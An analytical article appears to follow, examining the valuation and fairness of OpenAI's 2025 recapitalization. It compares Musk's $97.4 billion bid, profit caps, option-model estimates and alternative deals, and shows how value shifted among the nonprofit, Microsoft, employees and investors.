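| $30 billion, press reports in January 2025 | $157 billion, the last completed round | 19% | All |
| $30 billion, press reports in January 2025 | $300 billion, the round under discussion | 10% | All |
| $97.4 billion, Musk's bid | $157 billion, the last completed round | 62% | All |
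| $97.4 billion, Musk's bid | $300 billion, the round under discussion | 32% | All |
| $130 billion, the October 2025 deal | $500 billion | 26%, plus the warrant | Part |

Musk's $97.4 billion bid was a larger percentage of OpenAI's value than the nonprofit received in October if the company was worth less than about $375 billion in February. The bid was 62 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, but that valuation was four months old. Thurrott reported that the next round could value OpenAI at up to $300 billion, and investors soon agreed to that figure. The bid was 32 percent of $300 billion, which is probably the more accurate percentage. The same percentage of the $500 billion valuation at closing would be about $162 billion.

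As a share of OpenAI's value, Musk's offer overstates what the nonprofit should have received in October, because his group wanted all of the nonprofit's control and the October deal took only part of it. Suppose full control was worth 20 percent of the company and the nonprofit gave up half of that control. At a $300 billion valuation, $60 billion of Musk's offer would have been for control, and the other $37 billion, or 12 percent of the company, for the rights to profits. An equivalent payment in October would have been that 12 percent plus 10 percent for half the control, or 22 percent in total, which is less than the nonprofit got.

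The profit caps push the estimate back up. As the company's value grows, more of the possible outcomes exceed the caps, so the residual claim becomes a larger share of the company. In the option model, with caps that start at $272 billion and rise 20 percent a year for ten years, a volatility of about 36 percent makes the claim worth 12 percent of a $300 billion company. At the same volatility, the claim is worth about 22 percent of a $500 billion company. Half the control adds another 10 percent, which brings the total to 32 percent, or $160 billion. The nonprofit received $130 billion in shares and a warrant worth $2 billion to $27 billion, so on these assumptions it got $3 billion to $28 billion less than the equivalent of Musk's bid.

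That gap is too small to be strong evidence, given how many assumptions went into it. If the bidders thought OpenAI was worth only $157 billion, the gap would be far larger, because the equivalent October payment would have been at least 52 percent of the company, or $260 billion. The comparison between Musk's bid and the $30 billion in press reports is more robust, since his bid was more than three times as large for the same rights at the same time.

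### The case for treating the bid as a floor

If a buyer would pay $97.4 billion for an asset, a charity should need a good reason to part with it for less. Musk's group may also have been willing to pay more. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the group would match or exceed any higher bid. He also said it had made only a "limited review" of OpenAI's finances, and buyers with limited information are usually cautious.

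In counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) complained that his offer had artificially raised the minimum value people would expect for the nonprofit's interests.

 

Astral Codex Ten repeated a rumor that Musk expected the board to refuse his bid. His aim, according to the rumor, was to make it hard for the board to convince regulators that $40 billion, a figure Altman had reportedly floated, was fair after it had turned down $97 billion. Even if the rumor is true, $97 billion was still a real price, provided that Musk would have paid it.

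### The case against

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether Musk's group could and would have paid, and the letter gave the board little reason to think so. It included no proof of funds, no deposit and no fee if the buyers backed out. If the board had agreed to talks, the buyers would have gained access to OpenAI's books, projections and staff, which would have been valuable to xAI even if they then decided not to buy.

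OpenAI alleges that one of the backers, Ron Baron of Baron Capital, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI also argues that the bidders could not have based their price on its projections, as they said they had, because it had never given them any.

OpenAI also alleges that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. The allegation's source is a newspaper opinion column. A joke could explain why Musk offered $97.4 billion instead of $95 billion or $100 billion, but not why he offered nearly $100 billion instead of $30 billion.

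Musk's promise to withdraw his offer is weaker evidence that the offer was a sham than the board claimed. He could have preferred that the charity keep its assets and still been willing to buy them if it was going to sell.

Even a sincere bid from Musk would not have established fair market value, which assumes an informed buyer and a willing seller. Musk's group had not inspected the company, and the board did not want to sell. A competitor may also pay more than other buyers would, because it gains from removing a rival.

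### What the lawsuit added

OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships through a "sham bid". In August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims (BNN Bloomberg, *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). Musk had invoked a legal privilege that protects statements connected with a lawsuit, but the judge found that his promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from the court proceedings to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). Her ruling let OpenAI try to prove that the bid was a sham, but did not decide whether it was.

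Court filings that month also showed that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, about helping to finance the bid. Meta declined to join or to sign a letter of intent, TBPN reported. The request suggests that Musk made some effort to raise the money, and he would not have needed the money for a pure publicity stunt. It also suggests that he did not already have all of it. Meta's refusal ruled out one of the few companies that could have supplied a large part.

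The 2026 trial of Musk's own claims, which he lost, produced little new evidence about how his bid would be funded. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's finances, testified that a lawyer had asked California's attorney general to ensure that the nonprofit received proper value for its assets, according to AIChief. When the judge questioned him, he said he did not remember discussing the bid with Musk or anyone else in charge of Musk's businesses, according to a Verge report quoted by Reece (2026). The next day the judge said she would strike his testimony on the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it (Swift, 2026). If Musk's finance manager had no first-hand knowledge of a $97.4 billion cash offer, the cash was probably not ready.

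### Whether the board had to consider the offer

The directors of an ordinary company can usually refuse a takeover bid if they think the company will do better on its own. But once they decide to sell control, Delaware law requires them to seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. This is called the Revlon rule, after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company.

A charity has no shareholders who are entitled to the best price. Its directors must serve its purpose, so they can refuse every bid or accept a lower one from a buyer who would serve that purpose better. Suppose a charity exists to preserve a historic house. A developer who plans to demolish it offers $10 million, and a museum that would preserve it offers $6 million. The charity can choose the museum. It could not justify selling for $6 million to a second developer with the same plans as the first, because it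 would lose $4 million and gain nothing for its purpose.

Astral Codex Ten explains that directors may not sell a charity's assets for less than they are worth. Directors have to inform themselves about that value, and a credible offer for the same assets is relevant information. OpenAI's board did not have to accept Musk's offer, but if it planned to give up the same rights to someone else, it had to consider what the offer implied about the price.

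The board had plausible reasons to think that selling to Musk would harm the mission. OpenAI pointed out that the letter did not mention the mission, and cited a study of risk management at AI companies that gave xAI zero out of five. At the trial, according to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI's lawyer stressed that Musk had bid with for-profit investors, which implied that he would have run the assets for profit. Astral Codex Ten called keeping Musk away from the technology a fairly good justification for turning down an extra $57 billion, the difference between his bid and $40 billion.

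These reasons justify refusing Musk, but they don't explain why a different buyer should pay so much less. Under the first restructuring plan, the nonprofit would have given up its control and profit rights to a company that also answered to investors. The board would have needed to show either that Musk's price was unrealistic or that the new company would serve the mission well enough to make up for the lower price.

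OpenAI's position became stronger in May 2025, when it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It then told California's attorney general that Musk's bid would be irrelevant even if genuine, because the recapitalization involved no change of control. That is a good reason not to demand the full $97.4 billion, since part of that sum was for control. But the bid is still relevant, because the nonprofit gave up the residual claim that Musk's group had offered to buy.

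According to OpenAI, the directors met to discuss the offer before rejecting it, commissioned legal and financial analyses of its terms, and asked senior employees for briefings. OpenAI did not disclose in its counterclaims what value the financial analysis put on the nonprofit's assets. That figure would be better evidence of their worth in February 2025 than Musk's bid, because the analysts could have used financial information that his group had never seen.

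## Gain or loss against five alternatives

If OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, the nonprofit will probably receive less than its old rights would have paid. But it received more than OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have given it. Whether it is better off than with no deal depends on how much the old structure would have held OpenAI back, and there is little public evidence on that.

People can accept the same figures and still disagree about the deal because they compare it with different alternatives. Suppose they agree that OpenAI Group will pay its holders $500 billion in total, which gives the nonprofit $130 billion for its 26 percent, and that the old profit caps add up to $272 billion. Suppose they also agree on every assumption in this table.

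| Alternative | Shared assumption | Nonprofit would have received | The deal's $130 billion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rights enforced as written | OpenAI still pays out $500 billion | $228 billion | $98 billion worse |
| Old structure, short of money | OpenAI pays out only $350 billion | $78 billion | $52 billion better |
| December 2024 plan | The nonprofit gets 19 percent | $95 billion | $35 billion better |
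| Sale to the highest bidder | The buyer pays 32 percent of the company's value, like Musk's group | $162 billion | $32 billion worse |
| Caps lifted only for new money | OpenAI pays out $450 billion to everyone except the new investors | $178 billion | $48 billion worse |

The payouts are invented, and the table leaves out control, which the nonprofit would have lost completely under the December plan or in a sale. But even if everyone accepts the same numbers, the result ranges from a $98 billion loss to a $52 billion gain, depending on which alternative is used for comparison.

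### The old rights enforced as written

Let V be the total that OpenAI pays to all its holders, C the sum of the caps, and s the nonprofit's new share of the company. The old residual claim pays V − C once V exceeds C. The new shares pay s × V. The two are equal when V − C = s × V, which gives the break-even outcome:

V* = C / (1 − s)

The nonprofit does better under the new terms than under the old ones if OpenAI's value is below V*, and worse if it is above. With s at 26 percent, V* is 272 / 0.74, or about $370 billion, if the caps are $272 billion, and about $6.8 trillion if they are $5 trillion. Counting the nonprofit's old capped stake, worth at most about $6 billion, would lower either figure by at most about $8 billion.

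Caps could conceivably reach $5 trillion. If every cap rose 20 percent a year and OpenAI paid its holders nothing for 15 years, the caps would grow from $272 billion to $4.2 trillion, and V* would be $5.7 trillion.

The next table compares the payoffs if OpenAI paid out everything in 2040, when the warrant expires, and issued no other new shares. The last column covers warrants for 5 to 10 percent of the existing shares, whether they pay gradually or suddenly.

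| Total paid to all holders | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $5 trillion | New 26 percent stake | New stake with warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion | $52 billion |
| $370 billion | $98 billion | $0 | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $0 | $780 billion | $780 billion |
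| $6.8 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $1.8–2.1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $2.8–3.1 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29.7 trillion | $25.0 trillion | $7.8 trillion | $8.7–9.5 trillion |

The warrant hardly affects the comparison. If the caps are low, the warrant pays only at outcomes where the old claim would already have been worth several times more than the new stake. If the caps total $5 trillion, it raises the break-even outcome to $7.3 trillion at most.

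In the option model used earlier, with 60 percent volatility and a payout after ten years, the new terms leave the nonprofit better off in most outcomes but are a bad exchange on average. They pay more when the total is below V*, which happens 72 percent of the time if the caps stay at $272 billion and 94 percent of the time if they rise every year. But the old claim was worth $404 billion with fixed caps and about $255 billion with rising ones, compared with $130 billion for the new stake, because the rare outcomes above V* are so large.

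With rising caps and 30 percent volatility, the old claim was worth only $70 billion, and the nonprofit gained on average too.

Mowshowitz uses the old rights as his baseline when he calls the deal a theft of more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. His lower figure implies that the old rights were worth at least $380 billion, or 76 percent of OpenAI's valuation at closing. Of the 16 combinations of caps and volatility in the earlier table, only the one with the lowest fixed caps and high volatility produces a value that high. A $500 billion loss would make the old rights worth $630 billion, more than the whole company at the time, so it is possible only at a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion listing he also discusses.

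The best reason to use this baseline is that the nonprofit owned these rights and the investors had agreed to them in writing. Someone who gives up a contractual right can normally expect to be paid what it is worth, even if the other side finds the contract inconvenient. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk asked the court to restore the old arrangement by unwinding the conversion, and to award the nonprofit up to $134 billion. He lost the case.

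The comparison's weakness is that it uses the same V for both sets of terms. If the restructuring itself made OpenAI more valuable, part of the $500 billion wouldn't have existed under the old rights.

### The old structure without the change

OpenAI argues that the realistic alternative was a company without enough money to compete. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it named rivals with far more to spend: Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. OpenAI said that its lack of ordinary shares had made it harder to attract staff and investors, and warned that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI.

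OpenAI needed a great deal of money. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* put the company's projected cash burn (spending minus income) at $115 billion through 2029.

Some of the money it had already raised also depended on the restructuring. Published figures for the amount at risk differ:

- SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.
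- About $19 billion in commitments depended on ordinary shares in the new structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Particle News' *OpenAI Rejects California Exit Talk as Regulatory Reviews Threaten Restructuring*.
- Investors in two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion in total, by Obsolete's count.

Even the largest figure is less than a quarter of the projected cash burn. Losing that money would have hurt OpenAI, but its case depends more on the investors it would have needed afterwards.

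#### How much harm would justify the exchange

The nonprofit's old claim and new stake are worth the same if the old structure would have paid out C + s × V, where C is the total of the caps, s is the nonprofit's new share, and V is the payout after the restructuring. With caps of $272 billion, a 26 percent share, and a restructured company that pays out $500 billion, the break-even payout under the old structure is 272 + 130, or $402 billion. The nonprofit therefore gained if the old structure would have reduced the payout by more than about 20 percent.

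The more OpenAI succeeds, the more the old structure would have to have reduced the payout for the nonprofit to gain from the recapitalization. If the restructured company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gains only if the old structure would have reduced that by more than 47 percent. If it pays out $10 trillion, the reduction would have to be more than about 70 percent. With caps of $5 trillion, the nonprofit gains in the first two cases even if the old structure would not have reduced the payout, because its old claim would have paid nothing.

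The option model can average over all these outcomes. At 60 percent volatility, the nonprofit's old claim equals its new $130 billion stake if the old structure would have reduced OpenAI's value by 38 percent with rising caps, or by 61 percent with fixed caps. OpenAI's argument therefore holds if the reduction would have been at least that large. With rising caps and low volatility, the argument holds without any reduction.

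Astral Codex Ten used a loss of that size to explain how a buyout could benefit everyone. In its example, OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit but would be worth $100 billion outside it. A new company offers the nonprofit 40 percent of its shares for OpenAI. The nonprofit trades a $30 billion asset for $40 billion in shares, and the other shareholders get the remaining $60 billion. Any price between $30 billion and $100 billion leaves both sides better off.

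In April 2025, Luigi Zingales proposed a rule for dividing the gain on Chicago Booth Review's podcast: the charity should receive all the value OpenAI already had and at least a fraction of whatever new investment would add. Under the first table's assumptions, the nonprofit's payout satisfies this rule. The old structure would have given the nonprofit $78 billion, and the restructuring raises OpenAI's total payout by $150 billion. The nonprofit's $130 billion equals that $78 billion plus about a third of the increase.

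#### Whether OpenAI really couldn't raise the money

*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes Zingales's argument that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment "does not really constrain [OpenAI's] ability to raise funds". Later investors had much lower caps, so his argument is weaker for the investors OpenAI needed in 2025.

Zingales's co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, defended OpenAI's reasoning. She said that its $300 billion valuation could fall to nothing if it lost its technical lead, and that becoming a for-profit might preserve some of its influence over how AGI turned out. Zingales replied that a nonprofit shouldn't care about the money, and that the Charter says OpenAI should join forces with a rival that is about to build AGI first. But as OpenAI's lawyers reminded California, the Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" to be effective,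 so both sides can cite it.

Obsolete points out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted to buy more than OpenAI was selling. Obsolete suggests that this contradicts the letter, but the two are consistent. A round can be oversubscribed even if many investors refuse to take part, and those who bought had been promised a restructuring. The round does show that this promise was enough to raise money in 2024.

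Mowshowitz doubts that investors would have carried out their threat to reclaim their money, because those who bought at a valuation below $200 billion would hardly ask for a refund when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. The $6.6 billion invested in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion would have been worth about $21 billion at that later valuation, before dilution. If those investors had demanded their money back, OpenAI could have sold the same stake to someone else for about three times what they had paid.

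This reply is incomplete because most of the money that investors could reclaim came from the later round, at a $300 billion valuation, and those investors had made a smaller profit. The $500 billion price also reflected an expectation that the restructuring would happen. If it had failed, investors would have compared their refund with the value of a capped holding in a company that might have been worth much less. The later investors would have been better off with a refund if their holding had lost more than 40 percent of its closing value.

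After OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete. SoftBank evidently cared less about who formally controlled OpenAI than about getting ordinary shares without caps. That supports OpenAI's claim that the old financial terms were an obstacle.

A direct test would compare what the same investors offered for capped and uncapped interests at the same time, but no such offers are public. OpenAI raised $122 billion within five months of closing the recapitalization, which fits its argument that ordinary shares attract capital. But those investors were putting in new money, so their investment doesn't show that OpenAI also had to remove the caps on money it had received years earlier.

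A board deciding whether to accept a deal or do nothing is right to compare the deal with keeping the old structure. A right to most of the profits is worth little to a charity if that right prevents the company from making any. But this comparison is also the easiest to abuse, because the party that wants the change supplies most of the evidence about what would happen without it.

### The December 2024 plan

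The nonprofit clearly gained compared with OpenAI's first plan. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit would have received 9 to 19 percent under that plan, which would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion at closing. By that estimate, the final deal gave the nonprofit $35 billion to $85 billion more, plus the warrant and more control.

Comparing the final terms with the first plan is a fair way to measure what the attorneys general and the campaigners achieved. It would also be the relevant comparison for a critic who expected that plan to go through unchanged. Mowshowitz himself calls the result a big win compared with the first plan.

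Comparing the final deal with OpenAI's first offer can't show that the price was fair, because OpenAI chose the first offer. If it had started at $10 billion, the same final deal would look $20 billion more generous without being any better. Mowshowitz compares this to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it and calling that a success.

The plan is also a weak guide to what would have happened without the October deal. OpenAI withdrew it in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. Later that month its lawyers told California that critics were trying to block a restructuring "that is not being contemplated". If the negotiations had failed in October, the nonprofit would most likely have kept its old rights, at least for a while.

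### A sale to the highest bidder

An auction would have offered all the nonprofit's assets to any bidder. Zingales called Musk's $97.4 billion bid for all assets of OpenAI, Inc. a floor on the price. On the assumptions used earlier, that bid was equivalent to $3 billion to $28 billion more than the nonprofit received in October, too small a difference to tell whether a sale would have brought it more.

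An auction might have produced a higher price than a single bid. The buyer of the residual claim would have owned all profits above the caps, so Microsoft and the other investors would have had to outbid Musk to keep those profits from going to him. In the recapitalization, they received a share of the same profits without bidding against anyone.

Some critics wanted a sale so that people independent of OpenAI would control the money. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged California and Delaware to reject the plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. According to Astral Codex Ten, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, wanted the states to dissolve the nonprofit and auction its assets to fund a new charity unconnected to OpenAI's board.

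Chan Loui said that if such a charity were truly independent and decided that Anthropic was developing AI more safely, it could give Anthropic the money instead. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* suggests that a charity with $150 billion could lobby for binding safeguards on every AI company. OpenAI's nonprofit can legally make such grants from its new wealth, but its board is unlikely to finance a competitor because it also runs OpenAI Group.

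An auction price is an imperfect comparison because it includes a payment for control. A larger problem is that a charity with no need to sell shouldn't judge its position by what a buyer would pay. If keeping control served the mission better than any amount of money, as Not For Private Gain argued, the nonprofit should have refused even the highest bid.

### Lifting the caps only for new money

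Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have needed to offer future investors uncapped shares. But he argues that this was no reason to remove the caps on existing investments, and that doing so gave Microsoft and the others hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. His objection suggests a narrower deal in which new investors would get uncapped shares while everyone else stayed capped.

If OpenAI had sold new investors 20 percent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $500 billion, it would have raised $125 billion, slightly more than the March 2026 round. The new investors would have received 20 cents of every dollar paid out. The other 80 cents would have gone to the capped holders until they reached their maximum of $272 billion, and then to the nonprofit.

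If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $528 billion ($800 billion minus $272 billion). Under the actual deal, the same sale would dilute its 26 percent stake to 20.8 percent, and it would receive $208 billion. If the payout were $10 trillion, it would receive $7.7 trillion, compared with $2.1 trillion plus the warrant under the actual deal.

The break-even outcome for the narrower deal is C / [(1 − s) × (1 − f)], where f is the new investors' share. If f is 20 percent, the break-even outcome is about $460 billion with caps totaling $272 billion and $8.4 trillion with caps totaling $5 trillion. Selling new shares raises it by a quarter in both cases because the capped holders take longer to reach their limits.

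The existing investors gave up their right to be paid first, so Mowshowitz is wrong that they gave nothing in return. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion, the nonprofit now gets $52 billion that would previously have gone to capped holders. In the option model at 60 percent volatility with fixed caps, the nonprofit's gains in such outcomes are worth about $10 billion and its losses in better outcomes about $284 billion. With rising caps, the gains are worth about $43 billion and the losses about $167 billion. In both cases, the existing investors gave up far less than they received.

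OpenAI could have run into three problems with the narrower deal:

- **Microsoft's consent:** Microsoft could block a restructuring, and the stake it received in the actual deal was already worth more than its original cap. It would have had little reason to accept a deal that left the cap in place, unless OpenAI offered it something else.
- **Investors with refund rights:** The investors who could reclaim $26.6 billion had been promised an end to the caps. OpenAI could have treated them as new investors, which would have given them uncapped shares in roughly a tenth of the company, at the valuations they paid.
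- **Complexity:** Ordinary shareholders would have owned part of a company that also owed hundreds of billions of dollars to capped holders, with the amount growing every year. That would have been hard to explain in a stock market listing, and employees with old capped units would have worked alongside new hires with uncapped shares.

Microsoft's veto is the most serious of these, and Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI may have left itself no choice by giving others that kind of power over it. But the veto is a different justification from the need for new funding. It would have justified paying only Microsoft, which owned 27 percent of the new company, and not the early investors and employees who had no veto.

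To justify the recapitalization on funding grounds, OpenAI therefore has to show both that the old structure kept it from raising enough money and that uncapped shares for new investors would not have solved the problem. Its May 2025 letter addresses only the first point. If that narrower deal was feasible, the nonprofit could have benefited from new investment and kept most of the profits above the old caps.

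## Who received the value when the caps were lifted

Microsoft, OpenAI's employees and its other investors owned 74 percent of OpenAI Group at closing, a stake worth about $370 billion. They gained whatever the nonprofit lost by giving up its claim to profits above the caps. In the option model used earlier, the nonprofit's result ranges from a loss of about $276 billion to a gain of about $51 billion. Most of that range comes from not knowing whether the caps would have kept rising or how uncertain OpenAI's future was.

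### Ownership at closing

The maximum payouts in the table come from the 2023 agreement and exclude the yearly increases that began in 2025.

| Holder | Before the deal | At closing | What it gave in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Residual claim, a capped stake worth at most $6.08 billion, and direct control | 26%, about $130 billion, plus the warrant | Both profit rights and part of its control |
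| Microsoft | A capped claim to at most $92 billion | About 27%, or $135 billion | Its place ahead of the nonprofit, its consent to the deal, and some exclusive rights |
| Employees and other investors | Capped claims to at most about $177 billion, plus those of investors who joined after 2023 | 47%, about $235 billion | Their place ahead of the nonprofit and, for recent investors, the right to a refund |

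OpenAI has not published how the 47 percent divides between employees and investors, but Microsoft's stake allows a rough estimate. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent, according to the companies' joint announcement. Those rounds cut its stake by about a sixth, to 27 percent, so their investors probably owned about 17 percent of the company, or $85 billion. That leaves about 30 percent, or $150 billion, for employees and earlier investors.

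The recent investors had bought on the condition that OpenAI restructure, so the price they paid already reflected the expectation that the caps would probably be lifted. Microsoft and the earliest investors had agreed to capped returns when they invested, so uncapped shares improved on their original deal.

Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct equity in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave employees equity interests of his own that were worth a multiple of that.

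### What Microsoft traded

Microsoft's consent was valuable because Microsoft could have blocked the recapitalization. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which had let it take that business before a rival could, and lost its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI became free to develop some products with other companies, release certain models for anyone to download, and serve US national security customers through any cloud provider.

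In return, Microsoft kept its licence, which now covers models that reach AGI, and can now pursue AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

The Azure contract is larger than Microsoft's stake, but it is revenue, and Microsoft has to build and run data centers to earn it. If Microsoft's profit margin were 20 percent, it would make $50 billion in profit over the life of the contract. OpenAI would have needed to buy computing power from someone anyway, so the contract moved value to Microsoft only to the extent that OpenAI agreed to pay more than other suppliers would have charged. Neither company has published the prices.

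### How lifting a cap moves value

Suppose a company is equally likely to pay out $10 or $50. An investor receives the first $10 and a charity receives the rest. The investor gets $10 either way, while the charity gets nothing or $40, an average of $20. The two then agree to split everything equally. Each now gets $5 or $25, an average of $15. The agreement moves $5 of expected value from the charity to the investor, even though the company's prospects haven't changed and neither party has paid the other.

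The investor in this example also gave up $5 of the $10 it would have received in the bad outcome, and OpenAI's investors made the same trade.

Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, has the best-documented figures of the early investors. The next table compares its payouts under the old and new terms on about $13 billion invested. It assumes that capped holders would have shared the money in proportion to their caps until all had received their maximum, and that Microsoft's 27 percent stake is never diluted.

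| Total paid to all holders | Old payout, cap fixed at $92 billion | Old payout, cap after ten yearly increases | New payout, 27 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $67 billion | $54 billion |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $167 billion | $135 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $335 billion | $270 billion |
| $3 trillion | $92 billion | $570 billion | $810 billion |

With a fixed cap, Microsoft does better under the new terms if OpenAI pays out more than about $340 billion. If the cap rises by 20 percent ten times, the threshold is about $2.1 trillion. The increases had already given Microsoft much of what it would later gain from having no cap.

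Microsoft's shares at closing were worth about one and a half times its original cap. Employees and earlier investors as a group held about $150 billion in shares, less than their combined original caps of about $177 billion, so they mainly gained the chance of larger profits later. Microsoft may have won better terms because it had a veto. The difference could also arise because some of the others had caps of 100 times their investment, which they were less likely to reach.

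At the trial, David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, criticized the division of profits in the 2023 agreement, under which Microsoft could receive 15 times as much as the nonprofit could from its capped stake. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was that much more important, Luciano-Adams reported. This comparison leaves out the residual claim, which was by far the nonprofit's larger asset. The nonprofit's capped stake also had a higher cap relative to its contribution, 100 times compared with about seven for Microsoft. Schizer's objection is stronger if the agreement undervalued the nonprofit's contribution.

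Microsoft's Satya Nadella responded that the $92 billion had never been guaranteed. When Musk's lawyer wrote the figure down in court, Nadella told him to write "zero" or "negative" as well. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". That risk is a good reason for Microsoft to have earned its capped return, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft should receive more than the return it had accepted for taking it.

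### Gains by group

The option model can estimate what each group's old rights were worth just before the deal, assuming OpenAI was worth $500 billion before and after. The next table divides the value of the capped claims in proportion to the 2023 caps, then subtracts the value of each group's old rights from what the group held at closing. It leaves out the warrant, which would add between $2 billion and $27 billion to the nonprofit's holdings.

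| Assumption about the caps | The nonprofit | Microsoft | Employees and other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 60% volatility | −$276 billion | +$103 billion | +$173 billion |
| Rising for ten years, 60% volatility | −$130 billion | +$53 billion | +$77 billion |
| Rising for ten years, 30% volatility | +$51 billion | −$9 billion | −$42 billion |

Each row adds up to zero because the model divides the same $500 billion in two ways. If the deal made OpenAI more valuable, every group could have come out ahead. The model also omits the caps of investors who joined after 2023, and including them would reduce the nonprofit's losses.

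The last row shows Microsoft and the other investors losing money on average, yet they wanted the deal. They may have expected a wider range of outcomes than 30 percent volatility implies, or they may have valued ordinary shares for reasons the model leaves out, such as being able to sell them after a stock market listing.

### The critics' totals

Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost "in excess of $250 billion", and plausibly more than $500 billion, in profit rights alone, setting aside any loss of control. He bases this on Levine's total for the caps, the prospect of a $1 trillion listing and his own judgment that most of OpenAI's possible profits lie above the caps. His totals are informed guesses, since he leaves "the full calculation to others".

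Mowshowitz's post also contains an error that affects the estimated size of the loss. He first believed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, then added a correction saying that it was included. If the nonprofit's old rights were worth as much as everyone else's combined, the whole company would be worth $1 trillion on his first reading. The nonprofit would then have exchanged $500 billion for 26 percent of the company, or $260 billion, and lost $240 billion. On the correct reading, it exchanged $250 billion for $130 billion and lost $120 billion. Mowshowitz attached the correction to a comparison with Anthropic but did not change his loss estimates or an earlier sentence that describes the company as worth "well over $500 billion" once the nonprofit's interests are included.

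The ownership table sets an upper limit on the nonprofit's loss. The other holders owned $370 billion of stock at closing, so they can't have gained more than that at the closing price, even if their old claims had been worthless. The transfer could exceed $250 billion only if the capped claims were together worth less than $120 billion before the deal. Assuming fixed caps and high volatility produces a figure that low, but assuming rising caps does not.

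Some versions of the critics' case count the same value more than once:

- **The nonprofit's loss and the investors' gain:** These are the same money. Adding Microsoft's gain to the nonprofit's loss would count it twice.
- **The rising caps and the recapitalization:** In the option model at 60 percent volatility, the yearly increases had already cost the nonprofit about $149 billion, more than the $130 billion it then lost in the deal. A critic who measures the loss from the original caps blames the October 2025 deal for both.
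- **Several critics with one source:** Mowshowitz, Obsolete and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, all cite Brockman's promise that "all but a fraction" would return to the world. Their agreement is not independent confirmation of the loss.

Schizer said in a deposition that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had an interest in quoting him, but the statement is notable because Musk hired Schizer as an expert.

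Mowshowitz's estimate is less affected by hindsight because he published it when the deal closed. But the higher figure depends on success that had not yet happened. With caps fixed at $272 billion, the old terms would pay the nonprofit $468 billion more than the new ones if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion. The nonprofit would lose that much in a good outcome, but a fair price in October 2025 also had to account for bad ones. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the gap is $653 billion, which includes a year of growth nobody could count on at closing.

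In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the Midas Project made the broader charge that OpenAI had transferred more of the public's value to private interests "than perhaps any charitable organization ever". It put the amount at "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars", a range that fits far more of the model's results than Mowshowitz's figures do.

Whether the transfer was a record depends on which end of that range is right. The nonprofit became the largest charity in the United States with $167 billion, so a loss of $250 billion would be more than any other American charity owns. Showing that a loss in the tens of billions was a record would require comparing it with earlier conversions of charities into businesses, which the statement doesn't do. The statement also called OpenAI perhaps one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the group,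 concedes that the nonprofit's performance looks better when measured from its founding.

### Brockman's stake

Greg Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, which makes him one of its largest individual shareholders. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit. Molo also questioned him about a 2017 entry in Brockman's private journal that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

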